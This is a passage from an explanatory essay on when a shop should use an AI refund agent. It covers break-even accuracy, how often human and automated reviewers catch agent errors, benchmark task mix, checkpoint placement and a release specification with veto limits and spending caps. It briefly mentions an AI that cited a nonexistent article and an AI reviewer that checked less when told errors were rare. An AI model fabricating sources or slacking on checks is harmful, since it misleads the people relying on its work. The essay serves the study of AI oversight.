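With a review that costs 30p and catches 90% of failures, the agent that is right 97% of the time now gains the shop about 37p per request. The same review would make any agent with a success rate above 93.6% worth using. The review stops paying for itself above 99.66%, where the failures it prevents would cost an average of less than 30p per request. Between 99% and 99.66%, the agent would be profitable without review but more profitable with it.

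Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyses a similar model in which reviewers choose how long to check. Reviewers who know the AI's error rate spend less time checking as the AI improves, so the work gets faster, but the share of finished tasks that contain an error stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo uses the rule of three to work out when it is safe to stop checking. The shop would first need about 890 audited cases without an error.

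### How many failures reviewers catch

At a 97% success rate, the shop breaks even only if its reviewers catch at least 77% of failures. In several recent studies, reviewers caught a much smaller share.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. The agent asks for permission before it runs a command, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't protecting their own files. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests.

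Experts miss many errors too. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study in which 20 doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of these on average, and 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest.

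The table applies these shares to the shop, still assuming a 97% success rate and a review cost of 30p.

| Share of failures caught | Who caught a similar share | Average result per request |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more requests | £2.15 loss |
| 14% | All the testers | £1.90 loss |
| 33% | Doctors | £1.31 loss |
| 44% | Experts on teaching videos | £0.99 loss |
| 89% | Automated check of commands | £0.34 gain |

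In the first row, the shop loses more than it would with no review. The studies involved different work, so none of these shares is a forecast for refunds, and the shop has to measure its own.

Review works much better in some settings. According to *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One plausible reason is that reviewers pay attention when they expect mistakes. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs drafted by another AI system. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment tested only one AI model, but people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026)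 described similar behaviour. They checked less when busy or when the stakes seemed low, and one became more careful only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

Some errors are hard to find because the output contains no trace of them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up a citation to check that it is real, but has to redo the research to discover that the AI missed an important case. A refund can also look correct even if the agent overlooked a note in the customer's file. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in the 2025 study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not always be worse at noticing what is missing.

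A reviewer also has to act on what they notice. The *EduPanel* experts often disagreed with a planted error but rarely changed their own ratings. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags mistakes in US food-benefit payments for people to correct. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions met the target error rate when reviewers fixed all the real errors it flagged, but only 17 did when reviewers fixed 60% of them.

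Better tools can make review faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court documents used an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding a human reviewer after the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

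### When an average is enough

The loss model averages gains and losses, so a large L raises the success rate an agent needs but is not by itself a reason to use a worst-case rule.

The case for relying on an average is strongest when tasks are numerous and independent and mistakes are easy to correct, as in the road-building firm's sorting of notices. Suppose the shop's AI sorts 10,000 emails a month with 95% accuracy, and each success saves 10p while each mistake costs 10p. The shop can expect to gain £900 a month, and chance will rarely move the total by more than £10. A rule that allowed no mistakes would give up that £900 to prevent 500 trivial errors.

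Averages are also good for comparing systems and tracking progress while all-pass rates are still near zero. Suppose two systems each write 100 documents that must meet twenty independent requirements, and one system meets each requirement 70% of the time and the other 75%. There is about a two-thirds chance that neither writes a document that meets all twenty, but the difference between their average scores would be about 3.5 times its standard error, which is far too large to attribute to luck.

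An average success rate is less useful when some failures cost far more than others, so the shop should average the losses instead. The average loss isn't enough if one bad month could bankrupt the shop, which is why conditional value at risk measures the worst cases separately. The average loss also isn't enough if a single fault could affect thousands of refunds at once.

The person harmed may also get none of the benefit. If the agent reveals a customer's new address to an abusive former partner, the staff time it saved on other requests doesn't help that customer. This is a good reason for a veto criterion, even if the shop could easily afford to compensate them.

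### Comparing AI with people

The break-even rate of 99% assumes that the shop's clerks never make mistakes. If clerks succeed at a rate h and their failures cost the same, using the agent avoids an average loss of (1 − h)L per request. The break-even rate for unreviewed use then falls to

p = hL / (v + L).

If clerks handle 96% of requests correctly, the agent needs to handle only about 95% correctly. At 97%, it would leave the shop £1.96 per request better off than the clerks would. A manager who required 99% from the agent but not from the clerks would give up that money and keep a less accurate process.

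In some jobs, holding back an AI until it never fails could lead to deaths. If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, banning them until they have none would leave more people injured.

People's mistakes are easy to overlook because organisations often don't measure them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI-drafted hospital notes and found omissions in six. When six doctors wrote notes by hand for the same cases, 58% of their notes omitted the same item. The researchers concluded that the missing details were probably minor, but an audit of the AI drafts alone would have made the omissions look like a weakness of the AI.

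A floor for AI should therefore take human performance into account, as the objection says, but the comparison has to be fair to the people too. The clerks and the agent should handle the same kinds of request, since clerks will look worse if they get all the difficult ones. The comparison should also include existing checks. If clerks ask a supervisor about anything unusual, the shop should count the errors that remain after the supervisor has helped.

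Lijo recommends auditing the finished work from both arrangements without telling the auditors which is which. An organisation can then weigh any extra errors against the time saved. In Lijo's example, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks. The tool is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18/0.03).

Two arrangements with the same error rate can carry different risks. Suppose twenty clerks and the agent each have a 1% chance of misreading a new refund policy. The expected number of wrong refunds is the same either way. But the clerks are very unlikely to all misread the policy, whereas there is a 1% chance that the agent gets every affected refund wrong.

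The shop also shouldn't assume that clerks will be as accurate when reviewing the agent's work as when working alone. In an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and to 46% among the most experienced.

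### When an organisation uses AI where it is weakest

An accurate benchmark score may still not apply to the shop, because the shop's requests may be easier or harder than the benchmark's. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models this problem and finds that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks the AI handles worst.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let bᵢ be the share of the benchmark made up of task type i, uᵢ its share of the organisation's work, and ℓᵢ the average loss on it. Then

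loss in use − benchmark loss = (u₁ − b₁)ℓ₁ + (u₂ − b₂)ℓ₂ + … + (uₙ − bₙ)ℓₙ.

The difference is positive if task types that are more common in use than on the benchmark tend to have high losses. Suppose a benchmark weights three types of refund request equally, and two shops are considering using the same agent without review.

| Type of request | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share at Shop A | Share at Shop B |
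|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 99.8% | 33.3% | 80% | 20% |
| Partial refund | 99.5% | 33.3% | 15% | 30% |
| Disputed delivery | 96.2% | 33.3% | 5% | 50% |
| **Average gain per request** | | **−£0.50** | **+£0.58** | **−£1.09** |

Both shops would reject the agent if they relied on the benchmark average, which would be a mistake for Shop A. Shop B would be right not to use the agent for all requests, but could gain 31p per request by giving it the first two types and leaving disputed deliveries to people. Neither shop could work this out from the overall score of 98.5%. Gans therefore recommends that AI providers report performance by task category so that organisations can reweight the results. He also analyses when an organisation benefits from auditing its own mix of tasks first.

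An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives a more pessimistic account. It compares an AI system's abilities to a bridge with spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is made up of the long, weak spans, so the span under someone crossing it averages 6.8 metres. Gans argued that users likewise encounter a system's weak areas more often than a benchmark suggests.

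That conclusion depends on the benchmark giving every span equal weight regardless of its length. Many benchmarks instead deliberately overrepresent hard cases. *DelistBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can complete a database of corporate events, gives equal weight to three categories in order to expose rare but serious failures. *DelistBench* notes that real databases may contain far fewer hard cases and so need less human review. The condition in the later paper covers both situations. That paper and the earlier one are theoretical, so they don't show which situation is more common.

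### Where to put the checks

Refunds take several steps, and the shop also has to decide when a person should check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models jobs as sequences of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, a person checks only the last result. A longer chain needs no extra checks but is less likely to succeed.

Suppose a process has six steps, each check reliably finds any mistake made since the previous check, and the AI redoes the steps since then until they are all correct. If there are k steps between checks and each step succeeds with probability s, getting those k steps right takes 1/s^k checks on average.

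| When someone checks | Average checks if each step succeeds 90% of the time | Average checks if each step succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After step 6 only | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| After steps 3 and 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| After steps 2, 4 and 6 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| After every step | 6.7 | 8.6 |

One check at the end takes the least effort when the steps are reliable. If they are less reliable, it is better to add a check halfway so that a mistake doesn't spoil all six steps. Organisations can therefore remove checks as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues show that this can make productivity jump when a longer chain becomes worthwhile.

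The model is about labour costs, so it needs two changes before it can be applied to a refund agent. First, the check has to come before the agent sends the money, even if writing to the customer is the last step. Second, the model has to allow for errors that reviewers miss. A clerk who sees only the final amount may not notice that the agent opened the wrong order at step 2, so the agent should show the order and the policy it used.

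### A specification for the refund agent

Suppose the shop handles 20,000 refund requests a month, worth about £1,000 an hour. Its managers could write down these rules before seeing any test results.

| Result | Rule | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision and amount | Average gain, weighted by the shop's own mix of requests, must be positive and better than the clerks' | Blind audit of the agent's and clerks' work on recent requests |
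| Clear replies, quick service | Average, used to compare versions | Grades on the same requests |
| Share of failures that reviewers catch | At least 77% | Planted errors throughout normal shifts |
| Money goes only to the original payment method | Veto | Attempts to make the payment software accept another account |
| No customer sees another's details | Veto | Tests of access limits, attacks by hired testers |
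| One fault causing many wrong refunds | Limit on the total loss | Trial runs of the automatic stop |

For the first rule, the shop could have the agent process 4,000 recent requests on a copy of its records. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a similar method, which replays recent conversations using an unreleased model and checks the predicted failure rates against real use after release. Chatrath and colleagues recommend choosing the review policy on one set of cases, then testing it unchanged on another. If the shop keeps 2,000 of the requests for that final test and the agent gets 97% right, the true success rate is very likely above 96%.

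Two hundred planted errors would be enough to test the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 180, the shop could be confident that they catch more than 77% of errors. Some of the planted errors should come late in a shift, when reviewers are tired. The payment software must block every planted error in case a reviewer approves one.

The vetoes need a different kind of evidence. Even if the agent revealed no private details in all 4,000 test requests, by the rule of three it could still leak them up to 15 times a month. The shop should therefore give the agent access only to the records of the customer it is serving, and make the payment software reject any account except the original one. These limits hold whatever the agent does, as long as the software works.

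The shop can't test for every fault that might cause thousands of wrong refunds, but it can limit the damage. If the payment system stops the agent whenever refunds reach £2,000 in an hour, a sudden fault can't cost more than that before someone investigates. A smaller fault might stay under the limit, so staff should also audit 50 random refunds a day. If a fault affects 10% of refunds, they have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one that day. If it affects only 1%, the chance is 39%, and finding it will probably take a couple of days.

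At first, a clerk should review every refund before the money goes out. After about 890 audited cases without an error, the shop can stop reviewing ordinary returns but should keep reviewing disputed deliveries. It should bring back full review if the model or the refund policy changes. After any veto failure, it should suspend the agent until someone finds and fixes the cause.
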